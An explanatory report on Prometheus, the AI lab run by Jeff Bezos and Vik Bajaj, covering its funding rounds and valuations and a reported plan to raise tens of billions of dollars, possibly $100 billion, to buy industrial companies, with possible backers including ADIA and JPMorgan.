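# Jeff Bezos's AI lab and its plan to raise tens of billions of dollars to buy industrial companies

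## The February 2026 report and the lab behind it

Prometheus is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, runs it with Vik Bajaj, a scientist and former Google executive. It was called Project Prometheus until 2026. The company is in effect a research lab, with no product on general sale. It is developing AI tools to design physical objects, such as jet engines and computer chips, and to plan how to make them. On 26 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Bezos and Bajaj were also seeking tens of billions of dollars to buy industrial companies.

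The Argentine business daily El Cronista carried the article in Spanish. It reported that Bezos and Bajaj were in talks to create a new company, separate from the lab, that would invest in businesses they expected the lab's technology to affect. Two people familiar with the plans described it as a "manufacturing transformation vehicle" with tens of billions of dollars to invest, far larger than similar efforts by American venture capital firms. Prometheus had begun early talks with several large state-owned investment funds, including the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA). Bezos had also discussed a possible investment with Jamie Dimon, chief executive of the American bank JPMorgan.

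Everything in the article about this buying vehicle came from unnamed sources. Prometheus, JPMorgan and ADIA all declined to comment. The article quoted one backer by name, Robert Nelsen, a founder of the venture capital firm ARCH Venture Partners. He had told a health conference in January that he expected Prometheus to become one of the world's most important companies. Nelsen is an investor in the lab and one of its directors, so he has an interest in its success. He was also talking about the lab itself, so his remarks are not evidence for the plan to buy companies.

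Bezos partly confirmed the plan in June, when he told CNBC (2026) that "we may buy parts of companies" and help them improve their manufacturing. He said the plan was still being worked out and named no amount or investor. By then, press reports had put the target at $100 billion. Both men declined to discuss the effort with Axios for *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion*.

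### One fundraising for the lab, another for the vehicle

The sources for the February article described the buying vehicle as a holding company, a company whose main business is owning shares in other companies. *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things* (Hoffman, 2026) compared it to Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's group and the usual example of a holding company. A holding company can take small stakes or carry out buyouts, which are purchases of a controlling stake, often partly with borrowed money. The February article mentioned both investing in companies and acquiring them, which leaves open how much control Bezos and Bajaj want.

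ADIA is a sovereign wealth fund, or state-owned investment fund, belonging to the emirate of Abu Dhabi. Such funds often manage income from oil or trade surpluses and can commit very large sums for a long time.

Prometheus has raised money for its own research by selling new shares in itself. Bezos told CNBC that computing power takes a big part of the money and that creating training data is also very expensive. The buying vehicle would raise money separately and spend it on shares in industrial companies. Someone who invests only in the lab is betting that its tools will work and find customers, whereas returns from the vehicle would depend on the future profits of the factories and engineering firms it buys. The lab has received its money, as Bezos has publicly announced, but the vehicle's funding was still under discussion as of the February article.

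Press coverage often confuses the lab with the planned holding company. The opening sentence of the Financial Times article says the lab is raising the tens of billions. An English summary published the same day, PYMNTS's *Jeff Bezos' Project Prometheus Seeks Billions to Reinvent Industrial Giants With AI*, also applied the phrase "manufacturing transformation vehicle" to Project Prometheus, though the full Financial Times text uses it for the holding company. JPMorgan's role adds to the confusion, because the bank later bought shares in the lab and had also discussed investing in the holding company. In the next round of reports, in April, The Decoder's *Jeff Bezos nears $10 billion funding round for AI lab "Project Prometheus"* distinguished the two, reporting $10 billion for the lab and mentioning the holding company as a further plan.

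### Bezos, Bajaj and the lab's beginnings

Bezos stepped down as Amazon's chief executive in 2021 but remains its executive chairman, and he owns the rocket company Blue Origin. Bajaj is a physicist and former director at Google X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects. Lichtenberg (2025) recounted in *Jeff Bezos is reportedly becoming a CEO again* that Bajaj's work there with Google co-founder Sergey Brin included the driverless-car project that later became Waymo. Faisal (2026) wrote in *Jeff Bezos Is Back as a CEO* that Bajaj is also a Stanford professor, previously led science operations at Verily, the health business of Google's parent company, and runs Foresite Labs, an incubator that starts companies and supports them while they are small.

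Prometheus began at Foresite Labs in 2024, though the evidence for this is thinner than for most of the lab's history. It comes from two secondary accounts published within days of each other in November 2026, one by Faisal and the other by 宇航猿 (2026), a writer for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark. The latter's *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”* adds that the company's provisional name was FL2024-008 INC. The name is consistent with that origin, as the letters and the year seem to stand for Foresite Labs and 2024.

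Bezos gave the same date, telling CNBC that he "started out in late 24 with Vik as an investor" and took on an executive role only later, because the work had impressed him so much. So for a time Bezos was a backer, and someone else would have had to run the lab day to day. At some point Prometheus courted outsiders for that job. AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026) is about two researchers who heard a pitch to lead the lab and went on to found their own company, Accelerated Understanding, which presented its first AI model in August 2026.

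The public learned of Prometheus from the New York Times in November 2025. Citing three people familiar with the company, the newspaper reported that Prometheus had $6.2 billion, part of it from Bezos, and that he would be its co-chief executive. Semafor noted in *Jeff Bezos launching AI startup* (2025) that this was his first formal operating role since he stepped down as Amazon's chief executive. Few other details were available, and Lichtenberg, summarizing the news for Fortune, could not find out when the company was founded or where its offices would be.

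Bezos then said almost nothing about it for six months. On 20 May 2026 a television interviewer described the venture as AI robotics, and Bezos interrupted to correct him, saying, "We have nothing to do with robotics." GeekWire (2026) called his remarks the most detailed public description of the lab up to that point. Three weeks later he and Bajaj gave a joint interview to CNBC. Bezos explained that the story was leaking out and people were filling the gaps with nonsense. He said that Prometheus took up most of his time, and that he and Bajaj both took part in all the decisions rather than splitting the work. El Cronista had already reported, citing people close to the project, that he was active in daily operations.

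Prometheus has no corporate ties to Amazon or Blue Origin, according to Axios, although Bezos called Blue Origin a "case study" for the kind of customer he has in mind. At a conference on 17 November 2026, an interviewer asked him whether he would merge the three companies. *Such A Funny Idea* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that he replied, "I don't see that right now." He could change his mind, but for now owning Amazon shares does not give an investor a stake in the lab.

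### Staff, offices and the purchase of General Agents

The lab is small for the money it has raised. It had nearly 100 employees in November 2025, according to PYMNTS, and more than 100 by the time of the February article. Bezos put the number at about 150 in June 2026, and 宇航猿 put it at about 250 in November 2026, which would mean growth of two-thirds in five months. According to DELFINEO's *Jeff Bezos's AI lab Prometheus nears $38bn valuation* (2026), a summary by an investment research site, the Financial Times wrote in April that the lab had hired hundreds of people. That conflicts with Bezos's lower count two months later, and he was in a better position to know.

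The $12 billion round that Bezos announced in June works out to $80 million for each of the lab's 150 employees. Salaries can account for only a fraction of that, which supports his statement that computing and data are the large expenses.

The founding team includes Christian Bodnar and Nal Kalchbrenner, who came from research posts at Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Other early recruits came from OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta. According to El Cronista, the team has experience in language models, computer vision, weather forecasting and tuning advanced chips for physical simulations. Weather forecasting is relevant because it involves predicting how a fluid moves, and engineers face related problems with the air around a wing or the gas inside a turbine. In the spring of 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kyle Kosic had joined. Kosic co-founded Elon Musk's AI company xAI, led the construction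 of Musk's Colossus supercomputer and had also worked at OpenAI. His job at Prometheus is to build up its computing capacity.

The lab has also hired people from outside AI. 宇航猿 mentions veterans of aerospace, chemistry, materials and marine engineering, along with recruits from Waymo, Epic Games' game-engine division and the Red Bull Formula 1 team's advanced technology arm. Bajaj told CNBC that the lab wants such people because they know which problems matter to engineers and how to judge whether a solution is good.

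Prometheus has offices in San Francisco, London and Zurich. In February it was also recruiting engineers near New Delhi to build precise 3D models of components for machines such as engines, according to people familiar with its plans. 宇航猿 reports that in August 2026 the lab rented about 9,300 square meters of a former steel site in West Oakland, across the bay from San Francisco, because the building had a heavy industrial power supply. Writing software does not require that kind of space, but nothing published so far explains exactly what the lab will do there.

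Some employees joined Prometheus when it bought General Agents, a start-up that Sherjil Ozair, a former DeepMind researcher, founded in 2024 with William Guss, formerly of OpenAI. Its product, Ace, is a computer agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer, such as searching the web, when a user asks. The February article dates the purchase to June, which must mean June 2025, while 宇航猿 gives November 2025. PYMNTS says that news of the acquisition came out later in November, after the first reports about the lab itself. Most likely Prometheus bought General Agents in June, five months before the public knew the lab existed, and 宇航猿 mistook the date of the news for the date of the deal.

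### What investors have paid, and what the valuations mean

A private company has no daily share price, so its valuation is based on the price investors agree to pay for each new share in a funding round, multiplied by the total number of shares. Counting only the existing shares gives the pre-money valuation, which is what the investors judge the company to be worth before they invest. The post-money valuation also includes the new shares, and is higher by the amount invested. If a company is worth $30 million before investors put in $10 million, its post-money valuation is $40 million and the new investors own a quarter of it. Financiers label successive rounds with letters, so a Series B follows a Series A.

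News stories often give a valuation without specifying whether it includes the money being raised. This hardly matters when a company raises a few percent of its value at a time, but Prometheus has raised sums equal to a fifth or a third of its value, so the two valuations differ by many billions of dollars.

The $6.2 billion that became public in November 2025 was the Series A, and Bezos was its largest backer, according to Axios. The February article, citing two people with knowledge of the deal, put the company's valuation at about $30 billion, excluding the new investment. The post-money valuation would therefore be about $36.2 billion. PYMNTS reported the $30 billion valuation without mentioning that it excluded the new investment.

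On 20 April 2026 the Financial Times reported that the lab was close to raising $10 billion at a valuation of $38 billion, with JPMorgan and the asset manager BlackRock among the investors. DELFINEO says the $38 billion includes the new investment. On 11 June, Bezos and Bajaj announced a Series B of $12 billion at a valuation of about $41 billion. The backers were JPMorgan, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs, DST Global, ARCH Venture Partners and Bezos himself.

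The $10 billion round reported in April is almost certainly an earlier and smaller version of the $12 billion round reported in June, so adding them would count the same money twice. CNBC reported in June that Prometheus "is raising its Series B round to $12 billion", which suggests that the round had grown. In the same interview, Bezos referred to a single Series B, which the company had "just concluded". JPMorgan and BlackRock appear in both sets of reports. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, wrote that the $10 billion round closed in April, and added it to the $6.2 billion for a total of at least $16.2 billion, but the Financial Times had described the deal as near completion.

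| When reported | Amount | Valuation reported | Kind of valuation | The other valuation, by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (valuation: February 2026) | $6.2 billion | about $30 billion | pre-money | about $36.2 billion post-money |
| April 2026 | $10 billion | $38 billion | post-money, according to DELFINEO | about $28 billion pre-money |
| June 2026 | $12 billion | about $41 billion | not stated, probably post-money | about $29 billion pre-money |

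That leaves the Series A and the Series B, which total $18.2 billion. But 宇航猿 reports that Bezos put the total at about $14.5 billion on stage in November 2026, and also writes that the $12 billion announced in June included some funding arranged earlier. If both statements are right, about $3.7 billion was counted in both rounds, and the lab took in only about $8.3 billion of new money after the first $6.2 billion. This rests on one secondhand account of what Bezos said, and he may have rounded or misremembered. Still, an overlap would also explain an oddity in the valuations.

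The lab's post-money valuation, which includes the new money, rose 13 percent in well under a year, from $36.2 billion to $41 billion. Its pre-money valuation, which excludes that money, did not rise, going from about $30 billion to $28 billion and then $29 billion. Comparing the first $30 billion with the later $38 billion and $41 billion overstates the growth at more than a third, because the $30 billion is pre-money and the other two figures are post-money.

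The pre-money figures are also hard to reconcile. A company worth $36.2 billion at the end of one round should not be worth $29 billion at the start of the next unless something has gone wrong. On those numbers, the first investors would have lost a fifth of their money on paper, while the press was describing investors as keen to get in. The $41 billion could instead be a pre-money figure, which would make the company worth $53 billion after the round. But CNBC's presenter said that the round valued the company "now" at roughly $41 billion, and later called it a $41 billion private company, which is how people describe a post-money valuation.

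The overlap gives a simpler explanation. Suppose that about $2.5 billion of the first $6.2 billion came in early, and that the other $3.7 billion was the first installment of what the company later called its Series B. Investors could then have put in all $12 billion of that round at about the same share price, valuing the company at about $29 billion before the round and $41 billion after it. The April figures fit the same pattern, since $28 billion plus $10 billion is $38 billion. This is an inference from rounded numbers, and a published breakdown of the rounds could disprove it. If it is correct, almost all of the increase from $30 billion to $41 billion is cash that investors paid in, and their opinion of the lab's technology barely changed between late 2025 and June 2026.

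The valuation was still $41 billion in November 2026, according to Tiarsmith. The lab's funding rounds add up to at most $18.2 billion, which is less than the "tens of billions" that the February article described for the vehicle that would buy companies.

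## The vehicle that would buy the companies

On 19 March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Bezos was in early talks to raise $100 billion for a fund that would buy manufacturing companies and use AI to speed up their automation. According to the article, reprinted by the Greek newspaper To Vima as *Jeff Bezos in Talks to Raise $100 Billion for AI Manufacturing Fund*, he had been meeting some of the world's largest asset managers. He had gone to the Middle East a few months earlier to see sovereign wealth funds, and more recently to Singapore. A fund of that size would match SoftBank's Vision Fund and be far larger than some of the biggest buyout funds.

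The $100 billion figure is less well sourced than its prominence suggests. The Journal attributed the trips to people familiar with the effort. It cited investor documents for the name "manufacturing transformation vehicle" and for the lab's intention to start by selling software for engineering simulation and design. It gave no source in the sentence that states the amount. Bloomberg Law's *Bezos Seeks $100 Billion to Use AI in Manufacturing, WSJ Says* (2026) attributed the article as a whole to people familiar with the efforts and to investor documents, so the amount may well come from the documents, but the wording does not confirm this. A spokesperson for Bezos did not immediately reply to Bloomberg's messages.

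The documents are still the best evidence that the plan had gone beyond discussion. In February the name had come from two unnamed people. By March the Journal had seen it in writing, so somebody had drawn up a pitch for investors. But a pitch describes what its promoters hope to do, and they can change the amount, the legal form and the targets until investors sign.

The New York Times published its own report on the same day. A short summary on a news aggregation site, *Jeff Bezos in Talks to Raise $100 Billion Fund to Transform Companies* (2026), gives the amount as "up to $100 billion". A month later the Financial Times again reported tens of billions, according to DELFINEO. All of these reports are consistent with a plan to seek as much as $100 billion but accept $50 billion, so they don't show that the plan grew in March and shrank in April.

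The Journal also distinguished the vehicle from the lab, which it said was in separate talks to raise up to $6 billion, half the amount the lab announced in June.

| Source and date | Legal form | Amount | Targets | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, 26 February | holding company separate from the lab | tens of billions | industrial companies disrupted by AI | unnamed people |
| Wall Street Journal, 19 March | fund | $100 billion | chipmaking, defense, aerospace | unnamed people; investor documents for the name |
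| New York Times, 19 March | fund under the same holding company as the lab | up to $100 billion | companies that could benefit from the lab's AI | unnamed people |
| Financial Times, 20 April | separate holding company | tens of billions | engineering, architecture and design firms | secondhand summaries, which give no source |
| Bezos on television, 11 June | he did not say | he did not say | companies that could benefit from the technology | confirmed by Bezos, as a possibility |
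| Bezos at a conference, 17 November | he is not reported to have said | he is not reported to have said | some of the companies that use the lab's tools | one secondhand account of his remarks |

### A fund or a holding company

The newspapers used "fund" and "holding company" for what seems to be the same plan, but the two work differently. A buyout fund is usually a partnership that lasts about ten years. Investors promise a sum, and the manager calls for the money as he finds companies to buy. He sells each company after perhaps five years and returns the proceeds to investors, minus his share of the profit. He also charges an annual fee. A holding company has shareholders and no end date. It can keep a business indefinitely and use the profits to buy others, and an investor who wants to leave must find a buyer for his shares.

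The difference matters for the kind of work Bezos has in mind. He told Axios that asking a jet engine manufacturer for the same engine with 10 percent more thrust could start a ten-year program. The lab hopes to make such programs ten times faster, but if it only halved their length, a fund that sold an engine maker five years after buying it would do so just as the first new engine was ready. A holding company could keep the engine maker longer, which is a reason to prefer one, though no report gives Bezos's own reasons.

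Accounts also differ on how close the vehicle would be to the lab. The Financial Times described a separate company. People familiar with the discussions told the New York Times that the fund would operate under the same holding company as the lab, and Axios later wrote of an "affiliated" holding company. These descriptions are compatible if one parent company owns the lab and the vehicle as separate companies. Each could then have its own investors and accounts while Bezos and Bajaj ran both.

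Under that arrangement, the lab's investors would share in what the parent earns from the vehicle, such as management fees, only if the parent, rather than the lab, issued their shares. It is unclear from published reports which company did. A common parent would also have an interest on both sides when a portfolio company bought the lab's software. A higher price would benefit the lab's investors at the expense of the vehicle's, so both groups would want rules about who sets it.

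宇航猿 reports that outsiders, like Hoffman, compare the plan to Berkshire Hathaway, calling it an industrial Berkshire. Berkshire does show that one holding company can own businesses outright, such as the railroad BNSF, and also hold small stakes in listed companies such as Coca-Cola. In other ways the comparison is poor. Berkshire pays for its purchases largely out of its own profits and the premiums its insurance companies collect before they have to pay claims, whereas Bezos is asking outside investors for money. Warren Buffett, who ran Berkshire for six decades, was also known for leaving the managers of his companies alone, while the buying vehicle would exist to change how its companies work.

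Berkshire's 2016 purchase of Precision Castparts, which makes metal castings for jet engines, is close to what the Journal described. Berkshire paid about $32 billion. When the pandemic grounded airlines in 2020, it cut the value of the business in its accounts by almost $10 billion, and Buffett told shareholders that he had paid too much. Better design software would have done little for Precision Castparts that year, because airlines had stopped ordering planes. A single purchase of that size would use up about a third of a $100 billion fund.

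### Chipmakers or architects

The March and April reports name very different kinds of companies. The Journal listed chipmaking, defense and aerospace, while DELFINEO's April summary of the Financial Times listed engineering, architecture and design. Circlo, a little-known website, also mentions engineering services and architecture, but it probably drew on the same article. In November, 宇航猿 listed engineering, *jianzhu* and manufacturing. *Jianzhu* covers both architecture and construction, so it is unclear whether anyone has proposed buying building contractors.

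Many of the companies on the Journal's list are too big for the vehicle to buy. ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips, and GE Aerospace, which makes jet engines, are each worth well over $100 billion. Bezos could not buy either outright without heavy borrowing or partners. The vehicle could more realistically buy their suppliers, single divisions of large groups, or minority stakes.

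Buying defense or chip companies would also involve the US government. A federal committee reviews foreign investment in businesses with sensitive technology, and Bezos has been looking for money in the Middle East and Asia. The review is lighter when foreign investors are passive partners in a fund that Americans manage, which would be one reason to use a fund. Export rules also restrict which foreign nationals may see technical data about weapons. The lab has offices in London and Zurich, so it might have to keep some of its researchers from seeing the files of a defense company the vehicle owned.

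Some of the lab's appointments fit this list. To Vima reports that David Limp, the chief executive of Blue Origin, has joined its board. 宇航猿 reports that the lab's advisers include the chief scientist for the US Army's ground systems and Chase Johnson, a former lawyer for the weapons company Anduril, and infers that the lab plans to enter the defense industry. That is a reasonable guess about its customers, but the appointments are weaker evidence that it will buy defense companies, since a company that only wanted to sell software to defense contractors would hire the same people.

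An architecture or engineering practice has few machines. It sells the time of its staff, who can resign, and relies on its reputation and archive of past designs. Such firms cost much less than chip factories, so the vehicle could buy many of them. But the lab's tools could reduce their income. Suppose the structural design of a bridge takes a firm 1,000 hours, and software cuts that to 300. If the client pays by the hour, the firm loses 70 percent of its revenue on the job. If the client pays a fixed fee, the firm keeps the savings until competitors get similar software and lower their prices.

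Ownership can be an obstacle too. Staff own many of the large engineering practices and may not want to sell. Some American states, including New York, generally require licensed professionals to hold most of the shares in an architecture or engineering firm. A buyer there may have to settle for a minority stake, or for a separate company that provides the firm with software and office services.

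The name "manufacturing transformation vehicle" suits the Journal's list better, since architects are not manufacturers. The lab's product suits the April list at least as well, since Axios reported that Prometheus works on the stages before production, such as prototyping, and not on automating factories. That seems to conflict with the Journal's description of a fund that would push manufacturers toward automation, but aerospace companies also have design offices, which would use the lab's first products. Both lists may also be partial. A pitch to investors could easily name six industries, and each newspaper would then have printed the ones its sources mentioned.

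The reports also differ on why the vehicle would want these companies. A February Financial Times headline, cited in the online encyclopedia entry *Project Prometheus (company)*, refers to "industrial companies disrupted by AI". The New York Times and Bezos have both described them as companies that could benefit from the lab's technology. The same company can be both disrupted by AI and able to benefit from it. For example, if one valve maker adopts software that designs a valve in a day, its competitors suffer until they adopt it too. A buyer who expects this could look for a company whose owners are already worried and will accept a low price. But if the buyer is wrong about the software, he will own a struggling company without the technology to improve it.

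Hoffman writes that Bezos and Bajaj have been raising funds to buy industrial giants "or build competitors from scratch", an option the other accounts leave out. She gives no source for this, and the two men would not discuss the portfolio with her. A new company has no old equipment and no existing shareholders to pay off, but it also has no customers or track record, and getting an aircraft part approved can take years.

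### What Bezos has said in public

Bezos's fullest answer on the subject, a few sentences long, appears in CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026), the transcript of an 11 June interview. The presenter, David Faber, asked whether Bezos would buy companies that could use the technology, and whether Prometheus or a separate vehicle would do the investing. Bezos spoke of buying "parts of companies" and said it was premature to say much more. He did not address the question about a separate vehicle.

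Faber then asked whether this was a kind of private equity approach, with a portfolio of companies that become more valuable as the technology spreads through them. "I'm not sure I would frame it that way," Bezos said, and repeated that it was too early to talk about. He offered no other description. He may have been thinking of a holding company that keeps what it buys, or he may have wanted to avoid a term that many people associate with debt and layoffs.

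So Bezos has confirmed the idea of buying companies, but not the $100 billion, the legal form or the industries.

Buying "parts of companies" could mean buying a percentage of a company's shares or buying one of its divisions, such as the turbine business of a large engineering group. Bezos would own a division entirely, but shares might give him very little say in how the company is run.

Someone who owns all of a company appoints its board and, through the board, its chief executive. A sole owner can run the company at a loss for five years while engineers rebuild the production line, or give its test records to the lab, with no other shareholders to object. A sole owner also pays the most. Buying out a listed company usually means offering 20 to 40 percent more than the market price, and the owner bears the whole loss if the plan fails.

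With more than half of the votes, he can still choose the board, but American law protects the other shareholders from a controlling shareholder who enriches himself at their expense. If the company paid Prometheus for software or gave the lab its data for free, the same people would control both sides of the deal, and the other shareholders could sue if the terms were unfair.

A shareholder with 10 percent can vote but will lose if the other shareholders disagree. He may be able to negotiate a board seat or an agreement to test the lab's tools, but he cannot order the managers to redesign their factory around those tools. The advantage of a smaller stake is that the same money covers more companies. Leaving aside debt and the premium for control, $100 billion would buy all of ten companies worth $10 billion each, 51 percent of 19 such companies, or 10 percent of a hundred.

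Bezos seems to have moved toward the last of these by the autumn. At Semafor's conference on 17 November, according to 宇航猿, he said that physical manufacturing was a market of tens of trillions of dollars and could not be a closed system for a few companies. He said Prometheus would have to work with thousands of outside companies. It would also invest directly in some of the traditional businesses that use its tools, and would share in their growth. This is a Chinese writer's paraphrase of English remarks, so the exact wording is weak evidence. Taken literally, though, it describes Prometheus itself as the investor, which would not require a separate vehicle.

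In his answer on stage about merging Prometheus with Amazon and Blue Origin, he also said, "I have nothing to announce," according to Tiarsmith, so the remark was not about the plan to buy companies.

Small stakes make commercial sense. If the vehicle owned a maker of jet engines, rival engine makers would have to trust their unfinished designs to software from their competitor's owner. ASML, which Bezos named in June as a company that could use the lab's tools, would have the same worry if he bought another maker of chip equipment. Modest investments in many customers would worry them less. But the milder language could also mean that investors were reluctant to provide $100 billion, or that Bezos was being careful while negotiations continued.

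None of these accounts, the latest from 20 November 2026, reports that the vehicle has finished raising money, filed papers with a regulator, named a manager or bought an industrial company. The lab's only known acquisition is General Agents, a software start-up.

Some of these steps would normally require public disclosure. A fund that sells stakes privately to American investors usually files a short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, within 15 days of the first sale. A fund based abroad that took only foreign money could avoid this. Anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of the voting shares of a company listed in the United States must also disclose the stake. The purchase of a private engineering firm could stay secret for longer, because the notices that large buyers send to the American competition authorities before a deal are confidential.

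## Where the money would come from

News reports name only two possible outside backers of the buying vehicle, ADIA and JPMorgan, and neither has said that it will invest. The reports also mention several sovereign wealth funds, some large asset managers and the people Bezos met in Singapore, but don't name them. The Gulf funds and JPMorgan publish a fair amount about how they invest, so it is possible to estimate what they could afford and what would be normal for them.

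### The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority

The government of Abu Dhabi set up ADIA in 1976 to invest its surplus money, most of it from oil. ADIA does not disclose its total assets, but the consultancy Global SWF estimates them at $1.1 trillion, according to a September article in The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper. Between 45 and 60 percent of the portfolio is in North America.

ADIA has been shifting toward private equity, which is full or partial ownership of companies that do not trade on a stock exchange. In *ADIA raises allocations to private equity, financial alternatives in 2025*, Reddy (2026) reported that ADIA's target for private equity rose from 12–17 percent of its portfolio to 15–20 percent. On assets of $1.1 trillion, the new target is $165 billion to $220 billion, about $33 billion higher than before. In *The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority ups hedge fund stakes*, Warner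 (2026) also described tens of billions of additional dollars for buyouts and hedge funds.

ADIA's managing director, Sheikh Hamed bin Zayed, has also made an argument close to Bezos's. He wrote in the review that the benefits of new technology were spreading beyond the technology sector, and that he expected more opportunities in traditional industries as the new tools made them more productive. He also warned that these tools could disrupt businesses, and that investors should rely less on predicting outcomes and more on diversifying. His view supports putting some money into a plan like Bezos's, but not a huge amount.

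The vehicle would suit ADIA's usual methods. ADIA says on its page about private equity in 2024 that it invests through outside managers' funds, buys stakes directly and helps managers launch new ventures. Many of its deals that year were take-privates, in which buyers acquire all the shares of a listed company, or carve-outs, in which they buy one division of a larger group. Buying "parts of companies", as Bezos puts it, could include carve-outs. ADIA's recent industrial investments include Alvest, which makes airport ground equipment, and SK Specialty, a South Korean supplier of gases for chipmaking.

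Judging by its published deals, a single check of $500 million to $1.5 billion looks ordinary for ADIA, and $5 billion would be very large. In 2025 ADIA agreed to invest up to $1.5 billion in the logistics company GLP, starting with $500 million, and it committed $600 million to a group of Asian data centers. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, estimated that ADIA invested about $1.2 billion in AI in 2025 and committed at least $5 billion to private equity. The private equity total is probably much higher, since many commitments to private funds never become public.

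A $10 billion commitment would be less than 1 percent of ADIA's estimated assets but about 5 percent of its private equity. Paying perhaps $2 billion a year for five years would make the sum easier to manage. But *ADIA 2025* (2025), the fund's governance statement published by the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, also describes internal limits on the size of an investment and on how much ADIA can put into one sector. Even $10 billion would cover only a tenth of the highest reported target.

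ADIA declined to comment in February, and no report gives its position. Accounts of the annual review do not mention the vehicle, but that means little because the review covers 2025.

### Other Gulf funds and Singapore

No report names any Gulf fund other than ADIA, but Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi fund, would be a natural candidate. It has $385 billion and invests faster than ADIA for its size. It put about $23 billion into private equity in 2025, by EnterpriseAM's count. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Mubadala commits 44% of portfolio to US interests*, reported that Mubadala has more than 80 direct investments in the United States. Its focus may be shifting to Asia, though. In October it planned to keep investing about $39 billion a year while doing more in China, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Rahman (2026), in *Mubadala to maintain annual investment of $39bn with Asia in focus*.

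Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) has made the largest commitments. SoftBank's Vision Fund, the closest precedent for a $100 billion fund, depended on a promise of $45 billion from PIF and $15 billion from Mubadala. PIF is unlikely to repeat that soon. According to Patterson's *Disappearing Gulf Capital*, PIF's governor announced in April 2026 that it would cut international investments from 30 to 20 percent of its total. PIF has $925 billion in assets, so the cut would exceed $90 billion, about as much as Bezos reportedly wants to raise.

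War has made all of these funds harder to predict. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, two days after the Financial Times published its article. Iran responded by striking its Arab neighbors and closing the Strait of Hormuz, which carries a fifth of the world's oil. Patterson, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that Gulf governments would need more money for repairs and defense at home while earning less from oil and tourism. She expected less Gulf money to reach American technology companies, but she did not expect it to stop.

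The early figures contradicted her. Gulf funds invested faster in the three months after the war began than they had on average over the previous five years, according to Global SWF data in a June article in The National (2026). Only Qatar's fund slowed down, by about $2 billion a quarter. Hancock (2026), in *The U.S. and Europe feared the Iran conflict would curtail the Gulf’s*, also found that dealmaking had increased. Camilla Languille, who runs Mubadala's private equity portfolio, said at a conference in May that "the strategy does not change", according to Bloomberg's *Iran War Tests Wall Street Firms’ Addiction to Mideast Money* (2026). However, large deals take months to negotiate, so the funds probably decided on some of that spring's investments before the war. In the same three months, ADIA put $3.32 billion into emerging markets and only $1.58 billion into developed ones, which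 include the United States.

The main obstacle is the size of the request. Gulf funds committed $53.9 billion in 108 deals in the first half of 2026, according to Zawya's *UAE’s Mubadala tops wealth funds with $15.2bln invested in H1 2026*. That averages about $500 million per deal. Patterson cites an estimate that seven of the largest Gulf funds invested $119 billion in all of 2025. A $100 billion vehicle that relied on the Gulf alone would need more than four-fifths of what all seven invested that year.

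The Journal did not report whom Bezos met in Singapore. The country's two big state investors, GIC and Temasek, each manage hundreds of billions of dollars. Temasek might be interested because it owns about half of ST Engineering, a defense and aerospace group that could use the lab's tools. But Singapore also has private asset managers and the investment offices of rich families, so his trip does not show that he met either fund.

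### JPMorgan's Security and Resiliency Initiative

In March the Journal described preliminary talks for JPMorgan to back the vehicle through its Security and Resiliency Initiative. According to El Cronista, any money from the bank would come from the $10 billion it has set aside for investments under that program.

JPMorganChase launched the initiative in October 2025 as a $1.5 trillion, ten-year plan to "facilitate, finance and invest in" industries important to American security. Most of that is ordinary banking, such as making loans and arranging for clients to sell shares and bonds to other investors. The bank had already expected to do about $1 trillion of such business over the decade and aimed to add up to $500 billion. Only the $10 billion, less than 1 percent of the total, is for buying shares with the bank's own money.

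In its launch announcement, JPMorganChase offered "up to $10 billion" for such investments, but its website now lists "an initial amount of $10 billion", which leaves room for more. The program covers four areas: supply chains and advanced manufacturing, defense and aerospace, energy, and technologies such as AI and quantum computing. The bank divides these into 27 smaller fields, including shipbuilding and critical defense components. In April 2026, it extended the program to Britain and continental Europe (JPMorganChase, 2026).

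The program would be a good fit for a vehicle that bought chipmaking, defense and aerospace companies, as the Journal described, but not for one that bought architecture practices, as in the April reports. A pitch to JPMorgan would therefore probably emphasize factories, which may be one reason the published lists of targets differ.

In October 2025 the bank agreed to its first investment under the program, putting $75 million into Perpetua Resources, which plans to mine gold and antimony, a metal used in ammunition, in Idaho. The program's $10 billion would pay for more than 130 investments of that size. Giving Bezos even $2 billion would put a fifth of the money into one investment, and he, rather than the bank, would choose the companies.

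Banking law may also affect the vehicle's legal form. The Volcker Rule, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, stops banks from putting their own money into most private equity funds. Banks can still buy shares in ordinary companies, within limits. JPMorgan might therefore find it easier to invest in a holding company that owns industrial businesses than in a buyout fund. The bank could also lend the vehicle money for its purchases, and those loans could count toward the $1.5 trillion.

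### Bezos as adviser and applicant

Bezos sits on the advisory council of the program that might fund him. The bank announced the council in December 2025, with Dimon as its first chair. Other members include Michael Dell, the founder of Dell Technologies, and retired general Chris Cavoli, according to JPMorganChase. Members meet periodically to advise on long-term strategy, Fortune (2025) reported. A separate investment group is responsible for the $10 billion. Its head, Todd Combs, is a former Berkshire Hathaway investment manager who also sits on the council.

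Bezos therefore has a conflict of interest. As an adviser, he should help the bank choose the industries where its money would do the most good, but he is also raising money and would benefit if it chose the industries in which he plans to buy companies. He might also hear which manufacturers need capital, which could help him find companies to buy. Combs's staff, meanwhile, would have to judge a proposal from one of their chief executive's advisers.

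The three men already knew each other. In 2018 Amazon, Berkshire and JPMorgan announced a joint health care company, later called Haven, which Combs helped to set up. It closed in 2021 after achieving little. Combs also has experience of the risks of buying manufacturers. Buffett credited him with the idea of buying Precision Castparts, the jet engine supplier on which Berkshire later lost billions.

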